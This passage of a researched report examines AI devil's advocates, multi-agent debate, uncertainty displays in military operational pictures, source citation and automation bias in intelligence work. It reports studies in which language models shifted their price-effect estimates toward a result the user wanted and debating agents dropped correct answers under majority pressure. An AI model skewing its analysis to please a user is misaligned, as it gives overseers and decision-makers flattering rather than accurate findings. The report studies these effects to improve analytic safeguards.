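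Groups that worked with the version that helped had the highest accuracy of the five conditions, but they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did. This did not seem to lower their opinion of the advocate, since participants rated the interactive versions higher in quality than the ones that fell silent. But an agency that judged advocates by analysts' ratings of their own performance might have rejected the only one with any evidence in its favor.

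### A junior analyst and three seniors

Intelligence analysts rarely deliberate as equals. In the 2025 experiment, Lee and colleagues put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. With the advocate present, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without being punished, rose from 5.4 to 5.7, though this increase could be due to chance. One senior said the advocate was useful as a trigger at first but became easier to ignore over time.

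The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether decisions improved. A larger study by the same team gives reason to doubt that the decisions changed much. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 96 people in 24 groups, and the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. Half the groups had an advocate that wrote its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the advocate private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know this, so they couldn't tell which objections came from a person.

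The hidden channel, meant to protect juniors, made them feel less safe. Their psychological safety averaged 3.2 with the channel, compared with 4.3 without any AI and 4.1 when the AI wrote only its own arguments. Juniors watched the group dismiss their opinions as machine output. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained. Only 12 juniors used the channel, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the dismissal described in the interviews is a plausible reason for the drop.

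Intelligence agencies have good reason to keep the arguments staged by an AI devil's advocate separate from analysts' own dissent. If an analyst believes an attack is coming, the agency should record that judgment under the analyst's name, or at least as a person's view. If the AI delivers it instead, readers may discount it along with the software's routine objections.

### Getting people to share what they know

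An AI advocate may help more by drawing out information than by winning arguments. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group has different facts and the group can find the right answer only by combining them. In a task about a garrison, one analyst would know about the hospital generators, another would know about the ammunition, and a third would know that the reserves have not been called up.

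Two large experiments reached different results. One of them, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups were assigned no facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI facilitator increased how much information people shared, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

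Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three people choose among job candidates. All three members picked the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33 percent). With AI, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 percent) both when it wrote to members privately and when it wrote to the whole group. This is the best result so far for a system that includes an AI devil's advocate. But nearly everyone also received summaries, and many received nudges, so nobody can tell how much the advocate contributed.

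The result is also less reassuring about whether AI preserves rival hypotheses. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with AI as in groups without it. Groups counted as correct, and members earned a bonus, only if the vote was unanimous, so part of the improvement may come from groups agreeing more often. Each member's private information also initially pointed to a different candidate, whereas eight quiet springs would point every analyst toward an exercise. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared wrong favorite would make the task harder.

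### How many criticisms are useful

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has tried AI critics on real research reports, a method it calls red teaming. One model searches for recent academic studies. A second model reads those findings alongside GiveWell's own analysis, generates 20 to 30 possible criticisms, and selects the best 15. GiveWell instructs the second model to check that the report hasn't already addressed each criticism.

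Across six areas of grantmaking, about 85 percent of the models' criticisms either misunderstood the work or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. GiveWell later guessed that newer models had raised the useful share from about 15 percent to 30. Its researchers spent about 75 minutes reviewing the 15 criticisms for each topic, which works out to one useful criticism every 33 minutes at the lower rate and every 17 minutes at the higher one. The models didn't help filter their own criticisms, and their estimates of how much a problem mattered had little basis.

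These percentages depend on the judgment of GiveWell's researchers, who might have been too quick to dismiss criticism of their own work. The critics found relevant studies on syphilis treatment, which GiveWell had researched less, but added little on bed nets, which it had reviewed thoroughly. They apparently helped most when the search found evidence that the analysts hadn't used. That is a reason to give a devil's advocate access to the original reports instead of only the draft.

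### Debate that removes the correct answer

An agency could have several AI agents debate until they agree, instead of assigning one critic. But an agent with the right answer may give it up because the others disagree. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) compares this with human peer pressure and examines whether a group of mistaken agents can override one capable agent's reasoning.

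Suppose three agents answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then debate. When one agent disagrees with the other two, it switches to their answer 60 percent of the time, whether or not its original answer was right.

| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 700 | 808 |
| Two right, one wrong | 180 | 72 |
| One right, two wrong | 100 | 40 |
| All three wrong | 20 | 80 |
| **Majority answer is right** | **88%** | **88%** |
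| **Unanimous answers that are wrong** | **2.8%** | **9.0%** |

The debate didn't change any majority answers, but it raised the share of questions that every participant got wrong from 2 to 8 percent. It also made unanimous answers more common and less reliable. An agency that looked only at the majority's accuracy would miss the loss of 60 correct minority answers.

The 60 percent figure is invented, and real agents sometimes persuade the majority with a good argument. Debate is more promising when the agents have different evidence, because one can give the others new information. If all three read the same record with "drill" in it, they can only exchange interpretations of the same mistake. If the system has saved each agent's first answer, an analyst can examine any agent that changed its answer without citing new evidence or a specific error.

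A devil's advocate that never gives in avoids this loss, but the fact that it disagrees carries no information. It objects to every assessment, so it is equally likely to object whether the assessment is right or wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1. By contrast, in the earlier example of two models that each got 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, disagreement was nine times as likely when the main model was wrong. Readers should therefore judge the advocate's objection only by its evidence and reasoning.

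### When the instruction changes the conclusion

The way an agency instructs an advocate can also distort the advocate's analysis. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked 14 models to analyze simulated data on whether hospital mergers raised prices. The data included an average increase of 4.17 percent by the end of the period. In one prompt, they asked the models to determine the effect. In a second, they said the user wanted to show that prices rose, and in a third, that the user wanted to show they didn't. A sound analysis would find the same effect with all three prompts.

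Across 2,160 responses, the models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to change their answers most when the prompt named a desired result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller price increases when the user wanted to show no increase. Models newer than those tested may behave differently, but within the study, later models were both more accurate and more easily swayed. The pattern also appeared when Allen and Peterson relabeled the hospitals as shops, though this was not a fully separate test because the data had the same structure.

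The instruction "show that prices did not rise" can reasonably be read as a request for an argument, which the models supplied. A devil's advocate is given the same kind of instruction. If a model puts the chance of an attack at 15 percent when asked a neutral question, and at 40 percent when told to show that an attack is coming, the second figure reflects the assignment as well as the evidence. An agency should use the advocate's arguments but not its probabilities, and ask a separate model, with a neutral prompt, whether the arguments change the estimate.

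The main assessment needs the same protection, since the wording of an officer's question can also suggest the answer he expects. Agencies could ask the AI each important question under neutral and opposing instructions, and report how much the answers differ.

### What a tireless critic costs the reader

The strongest reply to Nemeth's findings is that they concern people, and an AI advocate avoids much of what makes the role hard for humans. It doesn't tire, colleagues can't ostracize it, and it has no promotion to lose by contradicting a general. It can also challenge a thousand assessments a day for very little money. In 1975 Wilson had to reserve the advocate for a few papers, partly because a senior officer's time was scarce.

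These advantages solve the problem of producing dissent, but they don't make anyone take it seriously. The seniors who ignored the AI did so partly because it wasn't a person and had no career at stake. When a colleague risks her reputation to warn of an attack, others have a reason to listen, because she would be less likely to do it without good evidence.

Reading the objections also takes time. GiveWell's researchers spent about five minutes on each criticism. At that pace, reading three objections to each of 1,000 assessments would take 250 hours. At GiveWell's higher rate of useless criticisms, 2,100 of the 3,000 objections would be useless, and analysts would soon learn to skip the objections. Each assessment would still be marked as having survived a challenge, which could make a commander more confident in it than the challenge justified.

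Using the advocate sparingly seems more defensible. It could review the kinds of papers Wilson listed, search the original reports, and object only when it finds something the draft omits or contradicts. The analyst could see its objections before finishing the draft, as Shryock intended. The agency should then count how many objections lead to changes, and stop using the advocate on subjects where almost none do.

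The closest AI equivalent of a genuine dissenter is probably a model in a separate channel that concludes "attack" when asked a neutral question. None of these experiments compared such a model with one assigned to argue for that conclusion. Researchers could use Nemeth's design to do so. They would give analysts identical arguments for an attack, tell half of them that the model had reached the conclusion itself and the other half that it had been instructed to argue for it, and measure how much each group reconsidered. If the first label proved more persuasive, agencies would be tempted to use it for assigned arguments too, which would mislead the commander about how much evidence there was for an attack.

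## Showing ambiguity and dissent in the common operational picture

An objection from an analyst or an AI devil's advocate is usually written in a document, but the commander is more likely to be looking at the common operational picture (COP). This is a map that several headquarters share, which lets them coordinate without first arguing about what is where. However, if the staff leave a doubt off the map, every headquarters misses it.

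### How military symbols express doubt

American displays use a symbol standard called MIL-STD-2525. In the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), a typical symbol has an icon, such as a tank, inside a frame whose shape and color show which side the object is on. The department published a new edition in December 2022. NATO's standard, APP-6, is closely related: NATO's *APP-6A* derives from an early American version, and the department aligned its 2014 edition with a later NATO one. Several of the 2014 categories express doubt:

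| Category | Meaning | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track | Yellow |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Probably friendly, but unconfirmed | Cyan, like a friend |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality | Red, like a hostile |

Suspect and hostile tracks are both red and differ only in their borders, so a viewer could easily confuse them on a crowded map. The standard comes closest to recording evidence for two explanations at once in its definition of a "zombie", a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control or follows a recognized traffic pattern.

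Doubt about location has its own marks, including an ellipse around the area where an object may be. A dashed border means that a unit is only planned or suspected to be at that spot. But the standard doesn't show this status on assumed friend, suspect or pending frames, so if a column's identity and location are both in doubt, its border can show only the doubt about identity.

### What the symbols leave out

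Each symbol has one frame, which shows one identity. A "suspect" frame doesn't show how likely the track is to be hostile or what else it might be. The numeric codes that systems use to exchange symbols have no place for a second identity or a probability.

Intent is even harder to show. A hostile frame around the forty tanks from the garrison would be correct whether they were there for an exercise, a bluff or an attack. The standard has an indicator for feints and dummies, so staff can mark a decoy once they have decided it is one, but it has no symbol for "a dozen of these may be inflatable, and one analyst thinks they are real". An operator could type that next to the icon, but software that sorts tracks by their codes would ignore it.

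The display can also add uncertainty. In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for Australia's defense department, Chung and Wark (2016) point out that grouping nearby objects to reduce clutter leaves information out. Even if the tracker has kept two possible battalions separate, the map may merge them into one icon when the commander zooms out.

### A fighter or an airliner

Suppose an aircraft is four minutes from the point where it could attack a warship. The fusion system gives a 60 percent chance that the aircraft is a fighter and a 40 percent chance that it is an airliner. A display that shows only the most likely identity draws the same red-framed fighter icon it would draw if the system were 99 percent sure.

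The red frame also mixes up the type of aircraft with the side it is on. If only four in five fighters in the area are hostile, the chance that this aircraft is hostile is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent, so the symbol is more likely wrong than right. "Suspect" would be more accurate, but it wouldn't show the officer that the alternative is an airliner.

A better screen would draw one yellow "unknown" symbol, because two symbols would look like two aircraft, and attach a small panel to it:

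| | Fighter | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 60% | 40% |
| Main evidence | No reply from its transponder | It is on a recognized air route |
| If air traffic control finds a matching flight | 14% | 86% |
| If it finds no matching flight | 93% | 7% |

The last two rows assume that air traffic control would find a match for 90 percent of airliners and for 10 percent of fighters, since a fighter might be shadowing a real flight. A match would divide the odds that the aircraft is a fighter by nine, from 1.5:1 to 1:6, and the lack of a match would multiply them by nine, to 13.5:1.

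These rows are the most useful part of the panel because the officer can act on them. If the call takes one minute and four minutes remain, the officer has time to make it. The panel should show both times. If air traffic control finds no match, the panel should still show the remaining 7 percent.

### Regions, branches and marks for age and source

Different kinds of uncertainty need different symbols on the map. A single region works when a unit could be anywhere within an area. For example, if a column left its last known position three hours ago and can travel 20 kilometers an hour, a circle with a radius of 60 kilometers shows how far it could have gone. But if the column is either back in the garrison or at the border, two small regions with probabilities would be clearer than one large region that also covers the empty country between them.

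To show rival hypotheses about intent, the display could use several small maps, each showing where the vehicles would be in six hours under one hypothesis. Chung and Wark describe an experiment in which marines better remembered the direction and distance of an enemy's expected position when the map showed it with arrows or shaded areas. But each drawing showed only one forecast, so the experiment didn't test how well people compare rival ones. In another study they describe, people were more confident in their estimates of uncertainty when they saw a model's result and its variations side by side than when the pictures alternated in a loop.

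The drawing style can also change how large a danger seems. *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) found that a moving set of possible hurricane paths implied a larger area at risk than the usual cone. The participants were not experts, but a staff officer choosing between the two styles to show an enemy's possible routes should expect a similar effect.

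Marks for age and source are simpler. The symbol standard already allows a date and time next to an icon. A display could add "3 reports, 1 origin" so the commander can see that the reports all come from one railway worker and don't corroborate each other. The mark could also link to the original reports.

### Blurred icons, gray lines and words

An icon can show doubt by becoming blurred or faded. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, had people decide whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly. One group saw icons that ranged in 13 steps from clearly hostile to clearly friendly. A second group saw the same icons with numerical probabilities, and a third saw clear icons with probabilities. The first group did as well as the other two on some measures and better on others. This works for two possibilities,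 but at the garrison, an icon halfway between "exercise" and "attack" might look like a bluff.

The number of levels of uncertainty a display shows may matter more than the style in which it shows them. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) compared blurred and colored icons, phrases and numbers in a simulated stock-buying task. Participants performed about equally well with each format, but they did better when the levels were finer. If that carries over to maps, dividing "suspect" into several levels would help more than redesigning its border.

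Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, compared visual cues with the phrases agencies use to express probability. Sixty-two Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets judged how likely each person in a network chart was to belong to an insurgent group. The line to each person either carried a phrase such as "highly likely" or showed the probability by its darkness or thickness.

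| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the intended probability (1 is ideal) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same answer when an item appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words were significantly better than thickness on the first and third measures, but not significantly better than darkness on any measure. No format brought readers close to agreement. The median reader took "remote chance" to mean 30 percent, although British and American agencies use it for probabilities of up to 5 percent.

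The participants had no legend, and 19 percent of them took darker lines to mean a lower probability. Reading the scale backward did not lower the sensitivity scores for either kind of drawing, so the scores overstate how well a display works without a legend. A commander who consistently reads the scale backward will still be badly misled.

Printing a probability such as "40%" would avoid most of this confusion. Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers?* that the benefits of numerical probabilities in intelligence assessments outweigh their drawbacks, and that practice can reduce the drawbacks. The Dutch experiment did not test numbers, but they take up little space in a panel. The shade of an icon can still help a viewer scan the map.

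### Do commanders slow down?

There is little evidence that showing uncertainty slows decisions, although commanders may object that they have no time for second-best explanations. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, Riveiro and colleagues (2014) gave 22 experienced air traffic operators an air defense task. One group's display showed uncertain positions as translucent circles and the accuracy of sensor readings as line thickness. This group took no longer, reported no higher workload and needed fewer attempts to settle on an identity. It was not significantly more accurate, and with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on speed or accuracy.

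In a submarine experiment, the right drawing of uncertainty improved accuracy. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) had 15 submarine officers decide when they knew enough about another vessel's position to fire a torpedo. Passive sonar gives a vessel's direction but not its distance, so several positions fit the same sound. One display showed the possible positions on maps and diagrams, and the other listed them in a table.

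The officers would have hit the target 80 percent of the time with the drawings and 62 percent with the table. They took an average of 582 seconds with the drawings and 695 with the table, but this difference could be due to chance. The improvement came from officers who did not teach this kind of work, and the experts did equally well with either display.

Both displays showed uncertainty, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding it. The drawings also contained somewhat more information. The paper reports a total of 37 hits and misses, but 15 officers with two problems each should have produced 30, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

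The objection applies more strongly to inexperienced staff. Chung and Wark describe a study in which greater uncertainty about the enemy's strength and position did not slow experienced marines, while inexperienced ones more often chose to wait. Training could help, since Files, Oiknine and colleagues, in *Practice with uncertainty integration improves performance on a qualitatively different task*, found that the benefits of practice with uncertainty displays carried over to another task and to new displays.

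### More red symbols

Showing uncertainty can make people more willing to see a threat, which is a more serious concern than speed. Operators in a study by Riveiro and colleagues identified more targets as hostile or suspect when they saw the uncertainty, and gave targets higher priority. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake.

Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, found a related effect in a game where players protected a city from missiles without knowing which objects were birds or planes. When players could see probabilities, they fired at objects that were farther away and less likely to be missiles. That may be a good strategy in a game where a mistake means shooting a bird, but it could be disastrous if the object is an airliner.

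Soldiers may also rely on an uncertain AI estimate when it is least accurate. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) put 36 soldiers in virtual reality and analyzed data from 29. The soldiers had to identify an approaching figure that wore friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. In some blocks of trials, a simulated AI estimate appeared above the figure as a partly filled bar or as ten dots, and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

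The estimate had little effect on errors overall. But for figures that started far away in unmixed camouflage, about 18 percent of "enemy" calls were wrong without the estimate, compared with 39 percent with the bar and 33 percent with the dots. The soldiers had otherwise been cautious about calling someone an enemy, and the estimate seems to have removed that caution. These percentages are imprecise, and a programming error prevented any analysis of response times.

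None of these experiments tested a full COP that an AI system had built from real reports. It is also unclear whether commanders would trust such a picture more if it showed uncertainty. *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) reports that some studies find more trust in simple displays with one clear answer, while others find that showing uncertainty brings trust closer to the level the data justify.

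Showing the consequences of each mistake along with the probabilities would be a better remedy than hiding the alternatives, because the single red symbol pushes the viewer toward "hostile" even harder. For the aircraft, the panel could read "If we wait: possible attack on the ship. If we fire: possible loss of an airliner." An agency should then test whether its own operators label more tracks hostile with the panel than without it.

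### A record for minority judgments

Probabilities on a map show how much doubt there is, but not who disagrees or why. ODNI already expects significant differences between agencies to reach the customer, and a short standard record would let the COP carry them. For the garrison, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Main judgment | Exercise 60%, bluff 25%, attack 15% |
| Minority judgment | Attack 45% |
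| Who holds it | A logistics analyst in the second channel |
| When she recorded it | 06:40, before she saw the main assessment |
| Reasons | Field-hospital generators and ammunition loading |
| Evidence both sides share | The railway worker's report |
| What would settle it | Blood deliveries, or an image of the rail yard |
| What it would change | Move one brigade today |
| Next review | 18:00, or when new evidence arrives |

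Readers can use the time and the shared evidence to judge how independent the dissent is. If an AI system wrote the judgment, the record should include the model's name and the instructions it received.

A small mark next to the map icon could open the record. The mark should show how many channels disagree, not how many analysts. The analyst should write the reasons herself, because an editor or a summarizing model could easily soften them, as officials softened the doubts about Curveball. At the review time, she can withdraw or update the judgment, but the system should keep the old version.

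A form for recording dissent needs to include the judgment, who holds it, their reasons, and the observation that would settle the disagreement. Without that observation, a commander can only choose whom to believe. A longer form would be more complete, but analysts would fill it in less often.

### When an alternative should interrupt

The display can hide most alternatives behind a mark until the viewer opens them. If a panel opened for each of 1,000 targets a day and took ten seconds to read, the staff would spend almost three hours a day reading panels. If panels opened for only 40 of those targets, the reading would take less than seven minutes.

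In the missile game, players did best when they could switch between displays, which is a reason to give users control of ordinary views. But an officer who can hide the possibility that a contact is an airliner may have it hidden when he orders the ship to fire. The system should therefore override his settings and show an alternative when it would change an action that is hard to reverse.

The probability that triggers an interruption should depend on the stakes. If shooting down an airliner is 50 times as bad as the expected harm from a one-minute delay, and a one-minute check would reliably identify the aircraft, the check is worth making whenever the chance of an airliner is above 2 percent. Delay becomes more dangerous as the aircraft approaches. With 30 seconds left, there isn't time to call air traffic control, so the panel should remove that option and show only the probabilities,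 the consequences and any faster check.

An enemy could exploit a fixed threshold by flying many aircraft along civilian routes with their transponders off, so that every track triggered a panel. The system could group similar tracks into one warning, as long as it still treated each track separately when someone prepared to fire on it.

A recorded dissent should interrupt under the same rule. The analyst's 45 percent need not appear every time the commander looks at the garrison, but it should appear if he is about to send the reserve brigade home. The panel should offer choices such as "request an image of the rail yard" or "send the brigade home now", because a button marked "OK" would let him dismiss the warning without deciding anything.

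## Keeping access to raw sources

The panel behind a map icon can link to the evidence for a dissent, but the link may lead only to a processed version. If that version is a database entry containing the word "drill", the commander can't discover that the speaker may have meant "operation". To catch that kind of error, someone has to check the original evidence.

### What counts as raw

Intelligence officers use "raw" to mean several things. A linguist may mean the recording of a call, while an analyst often means the linguist's translation. Each conversion, such as translation, makes the material easier to use but loses some information.

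| Form | Example from the garrison | What it no longer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Radio traffic recorded near the border | Anything outside the receiver's frequencies, range and hours |
| Image | A satellite picture of the column | Faint detail that processing smoothed away |
| Intercept | One call, cut from the recorded signal | The surrounding traffic, which might show whether the call was routine |
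| Interview report | A handler's account of what the railway worker told him | The worker's hesitations and the questions that prompted him |
| Translated text | "drill" | The word's other meaning and the speaker's tone |
| Extracted fact | "40 tanks, heading west" | The possible decoys |
| Summary | "The activity is consistent with the annual exercise" | The items that didn't fit |

How far back through the processing a reader needs to go depends on the suspected mistake. The original picture may be enough to tell whether a tank is an inflatable decoy, but a reader needs the audio to determine what a speaker meant. Storing every signal forever would be impractical. A reasonable minimum is to keep each item as it was before software first selected, translated or summarized it.

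### Directive 206 and the citation of AI output

US agencies already have a rule for tracing judgments to their sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgment, including an alternative hypothesis, depends on a particular source. Each endnote must include an identifier that authorized readers can use to retrieve the source. Analysts must also describe what affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives or possible deception.

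The directive does less to help a reader recover a lost hypothesis. Analysts should cite the most original source that is "in a form appropriate for use in analysis", which may be a translation rather than the recording. They may list background material, but not solely to show how widely they searched. So a reader could check every endnote in the garrison assessment without learning that a filter had buried the field-hospital intercept.

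Directive 206 dates from 2015 and doesn't mention AI. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information, which Federal News Network reported also covers AI-generated reporting and services. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Analysts have to give enough detail, such as the model version, prompt and settings, for readers to judge the tool's contribution.

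That standard doesn't cover a model's summary of secret reports. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a broader directive, directs agencies to keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practical and, with exceptions for security, to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced data. It also requires AI systems to let staff comply with Directive 206, but it doesn't explain what staff should cite. Suppose a model summarizes 60 reports and an analyst uses one sentence of the summary. Citing all 60 would suggest she had read them, while citing only the model would leave readers without the evidence. She could cite the passage that supports the sentence, along with a saved copy of the prompt and output. Directive 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year.

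The saved copy matters because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing note in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. They propose research into how to verify that language models meet Directive 203's standards, including traceability to sources, but don't suggest a measure. Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes that authors disclose their use of AI, certify that the generated information is accurate, and cite each piece of generated text. Readers would then know which sentences came from a model, but the certification's reliability would depend on how carefully the author checked them.

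### Whether the citations support the claims

One possible measure is how often a cited source supports the claim attached to it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links. Software matched each claim to its link, and another model judged whether the linked page supported the claim. For each of the 11 frontier models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

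The test may somewhat understate the models' performance. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have included some the link was not meant to support. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality.

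More searching made the citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to two tool calls, the cited sources supported 79 and 80 percent of the models' claims, respectively. With a limit of 150 calls, support fell to 17 and 58 percent. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many passages, as a fusion system must. Newer models may do better, so an agency should test its own model with as many documents as it will handle in practice.

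Accurate citations can make a bad explanation look well supported. A researcher at the National Intelligence University warned in June 2026 that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated content uncritically. A model might suggest that the garrison's vehicles are delivering flood relief and link to three accurate reports of flooding, none of which mentions the vehicles. It might also correctly cite nine reports of an exercise but leave out the one that contradicts them, and a citation check would not detect the omission.

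### How often readers open the sources

People rarely open the sources behind an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. They clicked on a cited source in only 1 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when there was a summary and 15 percent when there wasn't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after controlling for features of the search.

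People asked to check an answer may still not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, whose references they used most, the students' click rate was about 12 percent. They hovered over references more often, about 22 percent of the time, which suggests that people are more likely to read a preview than open a separate document. Intelligence analysts have more reason to check sources than students reading about a low-stakes topic such as autumn leaves, and an agency could log how often they do.

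Links can be useful even if each reader opens only a few. If ten readers each open two of an assessment's 30 links at random, together they will check about half the links. In practice, readers will probably check the claims that surprise them, so they may miss a false report of an exercise, which won't surprise anyone after eight quiet springs.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output without checking it. It can cause errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert.

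A randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong AI advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

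The size of automation bias varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which a supposed AI system first gave very experienced radiologists ten correct suggestions to build trust, much as eight correct assessments of "exercise" would. Wrong suggestions then cut their accuracy from 82 to 46 percent. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in only about 7 percent of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to abandon their first judgments.

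Military training may reduce the bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and reconsider after receiving advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for members of the public of similar age and education, after adjustment for other differences. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The members of the public took the test three years earlier, so training may not explain the whole gap.

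This result is only partly reassuring for fusion. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who starts from an AI draft may not have formed a view of her own. Kahn and colleagues also couldn't measure errors of omission, which are probably the greater danger here because an analyst who would reject a bad recommendation may not know that the software omitted or buried an intercept.

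Making checks easier should reduce automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Warnings may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. But the light would probably stay green if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

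### A system that leads back to the evidence

Each claim in an assessment should link to the exact passage that supports it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) shows one way, with highlighted text that opens a panel of source excerpts. For the intercept, the panel could show the original sentence and both translations, and play the audio. Ordinary software can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

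The system also needs to keep the items it rejected. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the citations a system displays as a complete record of what it retrieved. One design described in The Cipher Brief records each item's source, the system action that brought it to an analyst's attention, and the decisions analysts made about it. A fusion system should keep a similar record for items that never reached an analyst, so that someone can find out that the hospital intercept ranked 9,412th that morning. Ordinary software should write this log, because a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion.

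Analysts then need a way to search the originals without going through the fusion model. If the model indexed the intercept under "drill", a search for "operation" in its index may not find it. A basic tool that searches the original-language text and sorts by time, place and sensor would let an analyst list every intercept from the garrison area that morning, including any the model rated irrelevant.

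Auditors should pick some finished assessments at random and redo them from the original reports. Each auditor would receive the question but not the AI's answer, and would search both the accepted and the rejected material. Comparing the auditor's assessment with the AI's would reveal omissions that a citation check would miss, and auditors could trace each difference to the step that caused it. They could also check whether several cited reports share an origin.

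### What a 2 percent audit can find

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each day and the staff can read 200 of them. If they choose at random, any one mishandled report has a 98 percent chance of going unread. The chance of catching at least one of *k* mishandled reports is about 1 − 0.98ᵏ, assuming the reader recognizes the mistake.

| Mishandled reports per day | Error rate | Chance of catching at least one in a day | Chance in 30 days |
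|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 2% | 45% |

The audit would quickly detect a translation model that gets one report in twenty wrong, but it would be a very poor way to find a single lost warning. If the hospital intercept is the only serious error that day, the staff will miss it 49 times out of 50, and reading for another month won't help because the error happened only once.

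A day's sample also gives only a rough error rate. If the staff find 10 mistakes in 200 reports, the true rate could plausibly be about 2.5 to 9 percent, so they couldn't tell whether a software update had raised it from 5 to 6 percent. If they find none, there could still be about 150 mishandled reports that day. Readers will also overlook some mistakes. If they recognize only 80 percent, the chance of catching at least one in the sample when the error rate is 1 percent falls from 87 to 80 percent.

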